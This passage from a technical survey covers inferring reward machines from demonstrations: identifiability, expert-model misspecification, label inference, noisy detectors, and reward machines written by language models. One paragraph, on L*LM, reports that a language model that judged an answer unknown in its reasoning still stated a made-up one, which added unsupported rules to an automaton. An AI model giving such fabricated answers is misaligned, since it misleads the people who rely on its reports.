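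| Araki and colleagues | Environment model, goal and trap nodes | 500 or 550 | Approximate distribution over automata and rewards |
| Memarian and colleagues | Environment model, answers to questions | Several for each successful sequence | One automaton and one reward network |

The number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how efficient these methods are. The smallest numbers come from experiments that inferred only success or failure, and in two of them the researchers had also narrowed the candidates to a short list. Every method in the table that infers rewards of different sizes from behaviour alone used at least 100 demonstrations.

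Only two of the methods return a full distribution over structures. A distribution would be most useful for rules that the demonstrations barely test, such as recharging while wet. A single best machine doesn't show which rules are uncertain, so the user cannot tell which ones to check.

Except for Zhou and Li's method, which needs only the ability to act in the environment, the methods also need a model that gives the probable result of each action. Topper's search, for example, solves the product again for every candidate machine, which is feasible on a small grid. In KeyCorridor, where the layout changes every episode and the agent sees only nearby tiles, the search would have to solve a far larger problem thousands of times.

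## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

Topper and colleagues' recharge machine rewarded the agent for recharging while wet, even though their search used 1,000 episodes. More episodes might have corrected this error, because the expert did occasionally get wet. But no number of demonstrations can correct an error if the wrong machine leads to exactly the same behaviour as the right one. In 2025, Shehab and colleagues defined which reward machines an observer can tell apart, and gave an algorithm that recovers either the true machine or one that an observer can't distinguish from it.

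### What an observer can see

The expert knows which node the machine is at and chooses actions by state and node. An observer sees the states, labels and actions, but not the node or the rewards. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the most this observer can learn is how likely each action is in each state after each possible label history. Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy. If the label history σ leads to node u, then

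π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u),

where π is the expert's policy on the product of environment and machine. The observer can estimate the left side without knowing what the nodes are.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. An optimal policy here maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL, so each machine has only one. Machines that give the same rewards for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent, but machines that give different rewards can be too, depending on the environment. For example, machines that differ only in how they respond to the label D are policy-equivalent in a building without a room D.

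### Turning behaviour into constraints

The algorithm relies on a lemma that two label histories must end in different nodes if the expert behaves differently after them in the same state. This is true because the expert's choice depends only on the state and the node.

Suppose the expert in the patrol task can start in any room. An expert who starts in room B has the label history B and heads for room A. An expert who started in A and has just entered B has the history A, B and heads for room C. The expert behaves differently in the same cell of room B after these two histories, so the histories end in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

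To find a machine with n nodes, the algorithm creates a yes-or-no variable for every combination of node, label and next node. For the patrol machine, this makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 variables. The constraints are:

- Each node and label lead to exactly one next node.
- The two histories of a negative example never end in the same node.
- If the user knows that the time spent on a stage is irrelevant, repeating a label leaves the node unchanged.

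A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for values that meet a set of logical constraints. The algorithm starts with one node and adds another whenever no solution exists, so it returns a machine with as few nodes as possible. A single negative example rules out the machine with one node.

This gives the nodes and transitions. The algorithm then finds the reward values by maximum-entropy IRL on the product. Only this last step needs the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the expert acts optimally. The algorithm can still recover the nodes from a suboptimal expert, as long as the expert's errors depend only on the state and the node.

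### How long the histories must be

A negative example is a pair of label histories that the learned machine must send to different nodes because the expert behaves differently after them. There are infinitely many label histories, but Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to check those of up to |S|u² labels, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. A machine that agrees with every negative example up to that length also agrees with all the longer ones.

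When the true machine and the learned machine run side by side along one of these histories, the situation at each step consists of an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned machine. There are at most |S| × u × u such situations, so a longer history must visit one of them twice. Cutting out the steps between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation. Shortening both histories this way until they fit within the limit produces a negative example that the learned machine also breaks, which contradicts the assumption.

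For the patrol task, with 16 cells and at most four nodes, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. Nobody could estimate behaviour after every history of that length, but in practice a depth of six was enough. The solver found six solutions, all the same machine with its three non-initial nodes numbered differently. A user who doesn't know the true machine can also check whether all the solutions are renamings of one machine. If they are, that machine is the right one, provided the search allows at least as many nodes as the true machine has, because the true machine is then among the solutions. If the search allows too few nodes, it can still end with a single machine that is wrong.

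The required depth depends on the layout of the environment as well as the task. With a hallway between the rooms, the shortest history that reaches the last node grows from A, B, C to A, hall, B, hall, C, and the algorithm needed a depth of nine. The rule about repeated labels affects only the amount of computation. On the original patrol task, it cut negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 without changing the result.

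### When a prohibition leaves no trace

In another test, an expert rearranges three coloured blocks on three piles. The expert must build one configuration and then a second, without passing through a forbidden configuration. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step. Reaching the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards.

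After success or failure, no action affects the reward any more, so the expert acts at random and its behaviour does not show which outcome occurred. With histories of up to eight labels, the solver found a three-node machine that sends both outcomes to the same end node. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 solutions fitted the same behaviour. They conclude that recovering the four-node machine would take longer histories. Longer histories could rule out some candidates, but could not identify the true machine, because the expert behaves the same way in both end nodes in every state.

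The smaller machine can still discourage the forbidden configuration. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to about 100 after discounting, so a machine that gives 100 for the second configuration, 0.2 for the forbidden one and nothing afterwards leads to the same behaviour as the true machine. But it does not record which of the two configurations occurred, so nobody could use its end node to check whether a run had succeeded. An engineer who added a third configuration after that node would also be adding it after failure.

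Demonstrations therefore reveal a prohibition best when breaking it changes what the expert does next. In the recharge task, for example, an expert that gets wet goes to dry off. If breaking the rule ends the task, there is no later behaviour to learn from. If the expert never breaks the rule, its detours can still show that the forbidden event is worth avoiding, but the demonstrations don't constrain which state the machine enters after that event.

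### Working from a finite sample

Real demonstrations give only estimates of the expert's action probabilities, and two estimates almost always differ a little by chance. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair of histories as a negative example only if the difference is too large for chance to explain it easily. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimated distributions in some state, which is at most 2. If the observer has seen n choices in that state after each history, and there are |A| actions, the test requires

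2 × (2^|A| − 2) × exp(−nd²/8) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate that the user tolerates.

With four actions and α = 0.05, if the expert always takes one action after the first history and a different one after the second, then d = 2 and the test needs 13 observations after each history. When d = 1, it needs 51. A single short demonstration cannot provide that many observations, so this method is unsuited to the single-demonstration setting in which Zhou and Li filled in a machine whose structure they already had.

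Some accepted pairs will still be wrong, and one wrong pair can leave the solver without a solution. The version for finite data therefore treats negative examples as soft constraints. It switches to a weighted MAX-SAT solver, which enforces the rules that make the result a valid machine and satisfies as many negative examples as it can.

The table shows how many solutions remained in the block tasks, with demonstrations of 20 steps each. The first task is to build three configurations in order, with no prohibition. In both tasks the solver looked for machines with three nodes, so two solutions would mean one machine and a copy of it with the nodes renamed.

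| Demonstrations | Three configurations in order | Two configurations, one forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | – |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

The task with the prohibition reached four solutions sooner but never got down to two. The demonstrations left unclear whether building the forbidden configuration ends the task or has no effect. A suitable pair of histories would settle this even for the smaller machine, because an expert still working on the task doesn't act at random. But the expert rarely builds the forbidden configuration, and the random behaviour afterwards spreads over so many histories that none was repeated often enough in a million demonstrations.

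A further test used a simulated robotic arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The researchers generated a million demonstrations of 160 steps and divided the arm's continuous positions and speeds into about 17.4 million states. Depending on α, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were wrong, and the ordinary SAT solver found no solution. The MAX-SAT version found two machines. The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong examples, so the errors had not affected the result, but the data were insufficient to distinguish between the two machines.

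They also analysed 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a dark maze, each 22 steps long. With at most two nodes, the algorithm found a unique machine, which switches node when the mouse reaches the water. This agrees with earlier studies, in which the mice went for water first and then explored or went home. The inferred rewards explain the mice's behaviour much less well. The distance between the mice's action probabilities and those predicted by the machine was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a mouse that moves at random. Adding a third node did not improve the fit.

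### Evidence that never arrives

Bayesian inference has an exact counterpart to this kind of ambiguity. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, by Murjani and Patel (2026), proves that if two candidates give equal probability to everything a fixed way of acting can produce, the odds between them never move from their prior value. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under candidate 1 / probability of the data under candidate 2),

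and the last factor is always 1. The proof takes one line, but the result is easy to overlook in practice, because from inside a single run, odds that will never move look just like slow learning.

Murjani and Patel study unknown environments rather than unknown rewards. In their example, an agent in a maze can wait or run, and two candidate models describe how its observations depend on the history. Under the first, running reveals a cue that the agent saw at the start. Under the second, running reveals a random result. If the agent always waits, both candidates predict the same coin flips, so the data never favour either one, even though the agent visits every state of the automaton that tracks the cue in the first candidate. A single wait followed by a run could rule out the first candidate, because under it the result can't contradict the cue.

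They also give an algorithm that checks whether any amount of data from a fixed policy could distinguish two given candidates. If the policy could reach a situation where the candidates' predictions differ, the algorithm returns that situation and the action to take there. Its results matched those of a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tested.

Only part of this carries over to inferring rewards. The identity above is Bayes' rule, so it holds for reward machines. If two machines give equal probability to every action an expert could demonstrate, demonstrations don't change their relative odds from the prior. Policy-equivalent machines meet this condition whenever the inference uses the same model of the expert as the definition of policy equivalence. For example, if a prior makes the three-node block machine nine times as probable as the four-node one, it will still be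 nine times as probable after a million demonstrations.

The rest of Murjani and Patel's theory does not apply directly to IRL. They assume the policy is known and carries no information about which candidate is true, so their likelihood leaves out the probabilities of the actions. They treat rewards only as observations, but in IRL the rewards are hidden and the actions are the evidence. Their algorithm compares predicted observations, so it cannot certify that an expert's choices are insufficient to distinguish two rewards. A researcher also cannot simply change the policy to get better data, because the expert's policy follows from the unknown reward. The researcher would have to change the situation instead, for instance by asking the expert to start in a different place or work in a different environment.

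Reward values can be ambiguous even when the machine's structure is known. For example, in a task where the agent picks up a key and then unlocks a door, with γ = 0.99, one machine might give a reward of 1 for unlocking and nothing else. Another might give 0.495 for picking up the key, −0.005 for each step spent carrying it, −0.5 for dropping it and 0.5 for unlocking. The second is the first plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.5 while the agent has the key. Shaping changes the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so a Boltzmann expert behaves identically under both machines, and demonstrations cannot show whether the expert values the key for its own sake.

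An engineer can exclude the second version by requiring that ordinary steps give no reward, as in Zhou and Li's machines. But the machine predicts almost the same behaviour once the −0.005 per step is removed. With α = 2, the expert's odds of avoiding a wasted step would change by only about 1%. A few demonstrations therefore provide very little evidence about how to divide the reward between the key and the door, even when an infinite number would in principle settle it.

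### A wrong model of the expert

The discussion so far assumes that the inference uses a correct model of how the expert chooses actions. If the model is wrong (expert-model misspecification), more data can make the algorithm more confident in a wrong reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the common models tolerate when the expert's whole policy is known.

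An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer a reward with the right optimal policies even if the expert does not follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the expert takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. If the inferred reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about α, the confidence in the expert. The maximum causal entropy model gives the right ranking only if nothing is wrong except the weight on randomness. A model that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no errors.

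A habit such as closing every door can break the condition for the Boltzmann model, because the most frequent action is then not the best one for the task. Even a wrong α is tolerable only if the algorithm can rescale the rewards to compensate. A search that allows only rewards of 0 and 1, such as Topper and colleagues' on two of their grids, cannot do this.

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are essentially unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 holds for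 the distance between the true and the inferred reward. In the 2022 paper, they had expected small errors to have small effects.

For example, an expert can go straight to an exit or pass through a side room first. The expert's discount factor is 0.95, but the algorithm assumes 0.9.

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the exit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entering the side room | 0 | 9.95 |
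| Going from the side room to the exit | 1 | −10 |
| Advantage of the side room at γ = 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Advantage of the side room at γ = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The expert's choices reflect an advantage of 0.45 for the side room. The inferred reward gives exactly this advantage under the assumed discount factor, so it fits the behaviour perfectly. An agent trained on this reward with the assumed factor would still imitate the expert, but one that uses the expert's own discount factor goes straight to the exit. The error therefore matters most to someone who wants to know what the expert values or to reuse the reward elsewhere.

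The inferred reward in this example is strange because it gives almost 10 for entering a room and takes away 10 for leaving it. If the discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, the penalty would have to exceed 450 to reverse the preference. Limiting the size of rewards would exclude such cases, as would a symbolic constraint that reaching the exit cannot be penalized. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, provided the true reward remains among them. Even when restrictions rule out strange rewards, a small error in the discount factor can change which route looks best in a long task, because a goal reward of 1 received after 40 steps is worth 0.67 with γ = 0.99 and 0.45 with γ = 0.98.

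The 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, no bound below 1 holds, so in the worst case the inferred reward could rank policies in the opposite order to the true one. The simplest example is a reward so close to zero that the expert acts almost at random. Reversing the sign of every reward then changes the behaviour by less than the error in the estimate. One bad pair of rewards is enough to prove a theorem of this kind, so it does not show that such failures are common. Skalse and Abate suggest studying how likely they are when the true reward comes from a known distribution.

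### Fitting the data and capturing the task

Zhou and Li argued in 2024 that IRL puts too much weight on fitting the demonstrations. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies and an order that ranks each of them at least as high as every unacceptable policy. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. Topper and colleagues' recharge machine fit the data but was not aligned, because an agent that crosses the water and recharges while wet can earn more than one that takes a long dry route.

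The definition is hard to satisfy. In the cleaning robot's grid, suppose that a policy is acceptable only if it always reaches the charger. The obvious reward is 1 for reaching the charger, with γ = 0.9. Under this reward, a policy that takes the shortest route but falls down the stairwell one time in ten earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, while a policy that always arrives but wastes two moves earns only 0.66. The reward is therefore not aligned with the task, although its best policy is acceptable. Zhou and Li accept that even the expert's own reward may not meet their definition.

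Zhou and Li's remedy is PAGAR, described earlier, which trains one policy to do well under many candidate rewards. The simplest version of their theory assumes a finite number of policies, m of them acceptable. If at least one candidate reward is aligned with the task, the m acceptable policies take the top m places under that reward, so any policy that ranks in the top m under every candidate must be acceptable. The weak point is that the demonstrations cannot confirm that any candidate is aligned. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set of candidates and adjusting it according to the results, which requires a way to judge the results apart from the demonstrations.

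The blocked grid shows how the method handles rewards that the data cannot tell apart. Both "1 for the charger" and "1 for the charger, −1 for the bottom middle cell" fit the original demonstration. With the top left cell blocked, going to the charger falls short of the best policy by 0 under the first reward and by 0.19 under the second. Staying at the start falls short by 0.81 and 0, respectively. The lowest worst-case shortfall, about 0.15, comes from choosing at random at the beginning, going to the charger with probability 0.81 and otherwise staying at the start. The demonstration gives no reason to prefer a penalty of −1 over −2, but using −2 would lower the best probability of going to about 0.41. The method finds a sensible compromise between the candidate rewards, but the robot's behaviour depends largely on which candidates are chosen.

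Besides the DoorKey experiment described earlier, Zhou and Li used ten demonstrations from one maze to train agents in three others. PAGAR did better than GAIL and two other imitation methods, which is the transfer their argument predicts. On four simulated robots trained from recorded data alone, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score on three and left the fourth unchanged. The largest relative gain was from 81 to 93, averaged over four runs. The robot tasks are weaker evidence for the theory than the mazes because their scores are graded, with no line between acceptable and unacceptable policies. All the experiments measured the agents' performance, and none checked whether any candidate reward was aligned with the task, so the improvement could also come from training against varied rewards, whether or not any was right.

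## Where the events and the structure come from

A reward machine can only respond to the labels it reads. Most of the methods so far assume a correct list of events and a detector that recognises each one. If the list lacks an event that the task depends on, inference over nodes and reward values cannot make up for the omission.

### One missing or unreliable event

In the patrol task, the expert visits rooms A, B, C and D of the small building in order and crosses the hall between rooms. Suppose the designer leaves B off the list, so that it has the same label as the hall, and specifies that repeated labels leave the node unchanged. When the expert is in the hall after visiting A, the label history ends in "A, hall", and it is the same when the expert returns to the hall after visiting B. Any machine is therefore at the same node both times, although the expert enters B the first time and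 C the second. With these labels, a machine can express at most a patrol of A, C and D, so an agent trained on it skips B.

A designer can look for this error by grouping the expert's choices by the cells visited earlier. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after the same label history, the list probably lacks an event. The check cannot detect events that the expert never encounters.

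An unreliable detector causes a different problem, even when the list is complete. Suppose the detector misses room B once. The true patrol machine then stays at u₁ while the expert visits C, D and A, and leaves it only when the expert next enters B. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 10, each of these three choices has a probability of 0.08 instead of between 0.66 and 0.90. One missed detection therefore lowers the likelihood of the true machine by a factor of about 850. Thousands of clean observations can outweigh this, but one or two demonstrations may not.

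Even with correct labels, a learning method can leave out an event that matters. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Methods that search for the smallest machine consistent with the outcomes learn "reach the office" and leave out the coffee. That machine works in the original building, but if a second door let the agent bypass the coffee machine, it could skip the coffee. Testing in a changed layout would reveal the error.

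### Inferring labels from behaviour

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine without being given a labelling function in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their algorithm receives the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of environment states, and upper limits on the number of nodes and labels. From these it works out which states share a label and how the machine responds to each label.

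The method extends an earlier constraint-solving method by the same authors, which assumed known labels, by adding a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and label. For the patrol task on the 16-cell grid, with four labels, this adds 64 variables to the earlier 64. Every cell must have exactly one label. The first cell always has label 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in how the labels are numbered.

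The solver combines the new variables with those for the machine's transitions. Entering cell k moves the machine from node i to node j if cell k has a label that leads from i to j. Chaining these moves gives the node reached after any sequence of cells. As before, if the expert acts differently in the same cell after two sequences, the sequences must end at different nodes.

The guarantee for known labels also holds here, with the same bound counted in states instead of labels. For the patrol task, sequences of nine cells were enough in practice, compared with six when the labels were known. The solver found 36 solutions, all of which were the true machine with the true grouping of cells into rooms. They differed only in naming, as there are six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels. The method also recovered rooms with irregular shapes. In a warehouse task, it identified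 the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone of four cells.

Checking every sequence is expensive. At depth nine, the patrol task has 414 million pairs of sequences that must end at different nodes. Shehab and colleagues therefore also let the algorithm choose which sequences to extend:

1. Find the candidate machines that fit all the short sequences. At depth six, there were 1,152.
2. Take a sample of up to 200 candidates and look for pairs of longer sequences on which the sample disagrees. The best pair is one that half the candidates send to the same node and half to different nodes.
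3. Query the expert's behaviour after the 250 best pairs.
4. Where the behaviour differs, discard every candidate that sends both sequences to the same node. Then lengthen the sequences by one step and repeat.

If the expert behaves the same way after both sequences, the query rules nothing out, because two different nodes can lead to the same actions.

| | All sequences | Chosen sequences |
|---|---|---|
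| Length reached | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs that must end at different nodes | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With samples of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials narrowed the candidates to the 36 correct solutions. Random queries left an average of 378 candidates. The time saving is smaller than the memory saving because the initial problem at depth six took about 2,350 seconds.

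These experiments used exact action probabilities. With a real expert, somebody would have to lead the expert along each chosen route many times and record the next choice. By a statistical test the same researchers proposed in 2025, even the clearest difference takes 13 observations after each sequence. Seven rounds of 250 pairs of sequences would then require about 45,000 observed choices. Zhou and Li used far less data, as little as one demonstration, but they designed the structure by hand.

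The inferred labels also have no names, so a person has to look at the cells that share a label to see that they form a room. Each label belongs to particular cells, so a new layout needs new labels, and the method in its present form cannot be used for tasks like KeyCorridor. Users can at least tell when there is too little data, because the solver then returns several machines that are not renamings of one another.

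### Training the detector by gradient descent

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn a detector that works on coordinates or images. Their agent observes the true reward at every step, so the method does not learn from demonstrations.

A neural network takes the environment state and outputs a probability pⱼ for each of a fixed number of symbols, which play the part of labels. For each symbol j, a table Tⱼ holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another. If qₜ lists the probability of being at each node at step t, then

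qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ) and rₜ = qₜ R,

where R gives the probability of each possible reward at each node, and rₜ is the resulting prediction. Training compares the predictions with the observed rewards and adjusts the network, the tables Tⱼ and R together by gradient descent. This is possible because the model never makes a hard choice between nodes, so small changes in its parameters have small effects.

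Every probability comes from a set of scores divided by a temperature τ. Lowering τ pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1, which brings the result closer to an ordinary automaton. For example, two options with scores of 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.2.

Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks in which an agent had to visit items, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. Agents using the method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, whether they saw their coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. The advantage was largest when the task included items to avoid, which the researchers attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one. Allowing 30 nodes instead of five made little difference. But the researchers set the number of symbols to the true value, five, which a user would not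 normally know.

High training reward does not show that the symbols correspond to the items or that the automaton matches the task. To check this, someone would have to collect the images that trigger each symbol and see what they have in common. Adapting the method to demonstrations would also make it much slower, because the expert's actions are informative only through Q-values, which would have to be recomputed as the tables change.

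### Living with a noisy detector

Often a detector exists but makes mistakes. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. But because coffee is rare, Bayes' rule gives only a 65% chance that coffee is present when the sensor fires.

Their method therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each node. When the sensor fires, the belief that the agent has coffee rises from almost 0 to 0.65. The belief after each step is

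bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ bₜ(u) P(ℓ),

where the sum runs over every node u and label ℓ for which δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′. The agent's policy takes this belief as an input, and the reward is the expected reward under it.

The method also learns the machine from noisy data. For each episode, it draws ten possible label sequences from the probabilities and turns them into examples of success, failure or an unfinished task. Leaving an example unexplained adds a penalty, which is larger for sequences that come up often. A logic-based solver then finds the machine with the lowest total of length and penalties, so a noisy sequence can go unexplained if explaining it would make the machine too complicated. The method considers a new machine when its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes. It assumes the agent always knows these outcomes.

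In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, or two detectors were if either event could come first. When those detections were right 90% of the time, the method solved all three tasks in the office grid and performed nearly as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to train. At 80%, it still solved the two delivery tasks but did worse on visiting four places in order. A method that treats every label as correct solved these tasks without noise but did worse with it. Agents with recurrent networks did not solve them reliably at any noise level.

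When detections were 80% reliable, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. At that reliability, three required detections are all right 51% of the time and five only 33%, not counting false alarms elsewhere. The solver took up to 75% of the running time on the hardest instances of the four-place task.

The belief update treats every reading as new evidence, so if the agent stays beside the apparent coffee machine for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96. This increase is unjustified if the detector makes the same mistake every time it sees that spot. Parac and colleagues found that this did little practical harm in their tests.

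*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) reports a harder test with a simulated robot arm, in which a vision-language model supplied the labels from images of the scene. The table shows success rates when the agent took the labels as correct, used a plain belief like the one above, or used a belief that also included knowledge of what is physically possible.

| Task | Labels taken as correct | Plain belief | Belief with added knowledge | True labels |
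|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Without rules such as "a locked drawer cannot open", the belief did no better than trusting the labels. The gains came from adding these rules, which let the agent discount impossible detections. They were not enough for the second task, the only one that depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the vision-language model did least reliably. Someone also has to label some trajectories by hand to measure each detector's error rate, which the update needs. The user can also see from these error rates which events to distrust.

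A belief over nodes could also help inference from demonstrations, because the expert's later choices can correct some detection errors. Suppose that after the missed detection in room B, the belief still gives a 10% chance that the expert has visited B. The expert then enters C. An expert who has visited B is about ten times as likely to do this as one who hasn't, so the chance rises to 52%.

### Machines written by language models

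In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' ARM-FM system, a language model writes the reward machine from a description and an image of the task. It also writes a Python function to detect each event and an instruction for each node. A second model or a person critiques the result, and the first model revises it over several rounds.

The researchers used GPT-4o for most tasks. Besides KeyCorridor, the agents solved two other hard MiniGrid tasks, opening two locked doors in turn and clearing a blocked door. Ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a curiosity bonus, and a language model acting directly all failed on these three tasks. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. In most of the robot-arm tasks, agents trained with the machine succeeded more often than agents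 trained on the final reward alone. No baseline used a machine written by an engineer, so the experiments do not show how these machines compare with hand-written ones.

People stepped in for some of the tasks:

| Task | Problem with the generated machine | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | It ignored a dropped key | Asked for a transition back |
| KeyCorridor | Its rewards were too rare | Suggested rewarding progress through rooms |
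| Robot arm | The agent grasped the object but did not move it | Rescaled the reward values |

Other errors remain in the published machines. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the nodes earns a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the first condition, but the robot-arm machine does not. The agent earns 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then loses 0.40 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial node. Each round earns 0.20, so eight rounds earn more than the 1.50 for success. A person had rescaled these rewards, so the language model may not have caused the error.

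The published machine for the Minecraft-like world assigns rewards to transitions that do not exist, such as getting a diamond at the initial node. As written, it would reward only getting the wood. Since the agent learned the whole sequence, the code that ran probably differed from the published machine.

A program can add up the rewards around every loop and check that every reward belongs to a real transition, which would catch both kinds of error before training. Errors in the detectors are harder to find this way. In the task with two locked doors, the function for "entered the goal room" tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. The KeyCorridor machine refers to a purple door and a red door, so it fits only layouts with those colours in the right places. Running the detectors on a few recorded episodes from different layouts would expose these assumptions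 about layout.

More recent results suggest that language models write the structure quite reliably. Parac and Ardon asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model, to write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed, which a program can detect. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct. But Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so the agents' success rates do not reflect errors in the generated machines.

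### Language for the structure, demonstrations for the values

A description can leave out a rule that a demonstration shows. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model the description "avoid lava and eventually recharge", which omits the rule about drying off after getting wet. It combined this description with two demonstrations, one of which included a detour to dry off.

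Their algorithm finds two small automata that fit the examples so far and chooses a sequence of tile colours that one accepts and the other rejects. It then asks the language model whether that sequence completes the task, allowing the answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". The search method that Vazquez-Chanlatte's group introduced in 2021 derives further examples from the demonstrations. The algorithm did not consistently find the right automaton from either the description or the demonstrations alone.

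Allowing the model to answer "unsure" greatly improved the results. Without that option, it often wrote in its reasoning that the answer was unknown and then gave a made-up one, which added unsupported rules to the automaton. The researchers also asked for a whole automaton at once and got a seemingly random structure. The 114 correct machines in Parac and Ardon's test suggest that such failures are no longer general.

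L\*LM outputs an automaton that accepts or rejects a sequence but has no reward values. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a complete reward function. A language model proposes reward programs, and an evolutionary search improves them to account for the expert's trajectories. The resulting rewards trained strong policies in simulated robot control, a language-guided grid world and Android phone tasks. The language model writes both the structure and the reward values, and the demonstrations are used to select among its programs.

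No published method appears to have a language model write a symbolic reward machine with holes and then infer the values as Zhou and Li do. The combination looks feasible. The robot-arm machine had a usable structure but poor values, and Zhou and Li's inference addresses that problem. A language model could also write the symbolic constraints. In Zhou and Li's experiments, the most important constraints only specified whether each value was a reward or a penalty. For the robot arm, a further constraint that the values for approaching, grasping and letting go add up to at most zero would prevent the arm from gaining reward by repeating those steps.

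The main risk is a faulty detector, because the inference would fit values to whatever the detector outputs. If "entered the goal room" fires in the wrong place, a demonstration that passes through that place makes the false event look valuable. In Zhou and Li's method, the network f could help reveal missing events, since it scores raw observations without using the labels. If f repeatedly scores one kind of step far above or below the machine's output, a person could look at those steps and decide whether to add another event to the list.

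## Expressive formalisms and tractable inference

An engineer or a language model writing a reward has to choose a formal language for it. The choices range from weighted sums of features to full programs. A more expressive language can express more tasks, but an inference algorithm usually has to search more candidates and solve a harder planning problem for each one.

### What each language can express

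Each row of the table gives a task that the language in the row above cannot express.

| Language | Example task | Why the language above fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward linear in features | Reach the charger, avoid the stairwell | – |
| Markov reward | Enter cells that are red or wet, but not both | If red and wet each add 1, together they add 2 |
| Temporal logic on finite sequences | Get coffee, then go to the office | The reward depends on the past |
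| Accepting automaton | Open doors an even number of times | The logic cannot track odd and even |
| Reward machine | Deliver strong coffee for 2 or weak coffee for 1 | An automaton only accepts or rejects |
| Machine with one counter | See A any number of times, then C equally often | A finite set of nodes cannot hold an unlimited count |
| Machine with a stack | Walk any route, then retrace it | One counter cannot store the order of the moves |
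| Machine with several counters | See A, B and C equally often, in that order | Matching B against A empties the stack |
| Symbolic reward machine | Earn less the more energy the robot has used so far | Counters follow labels, not measured quantities |
| Reward program | Cancel an earlier reward after a later event | A machine rewards only the latest step |

The order is only approximate. A Markov reward can make one cell worth twice as much as another, but a temporal logic formula cannot, because it only distinguishes success from failure. The symbolic machines in the table are Zhou and Li's, whose guards and rewards can use the whole trajectory. A reward program can do little that these machines cannot, apart from revising earlier rewards.

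Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested in 2020 that richer grammars might be worth combining with reward machines. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) added counters. A transition can test whether a counter is zero and can add a fixed number to it. In one example, a cell shows the letter A for an unknown number of visits and then changes to B. The agent must then visit C as many times as it saw A. Two working nodes and one counter are enough for this task, however many times A appears. With two counters, such a machine can carry out any computation on the labels.

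### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

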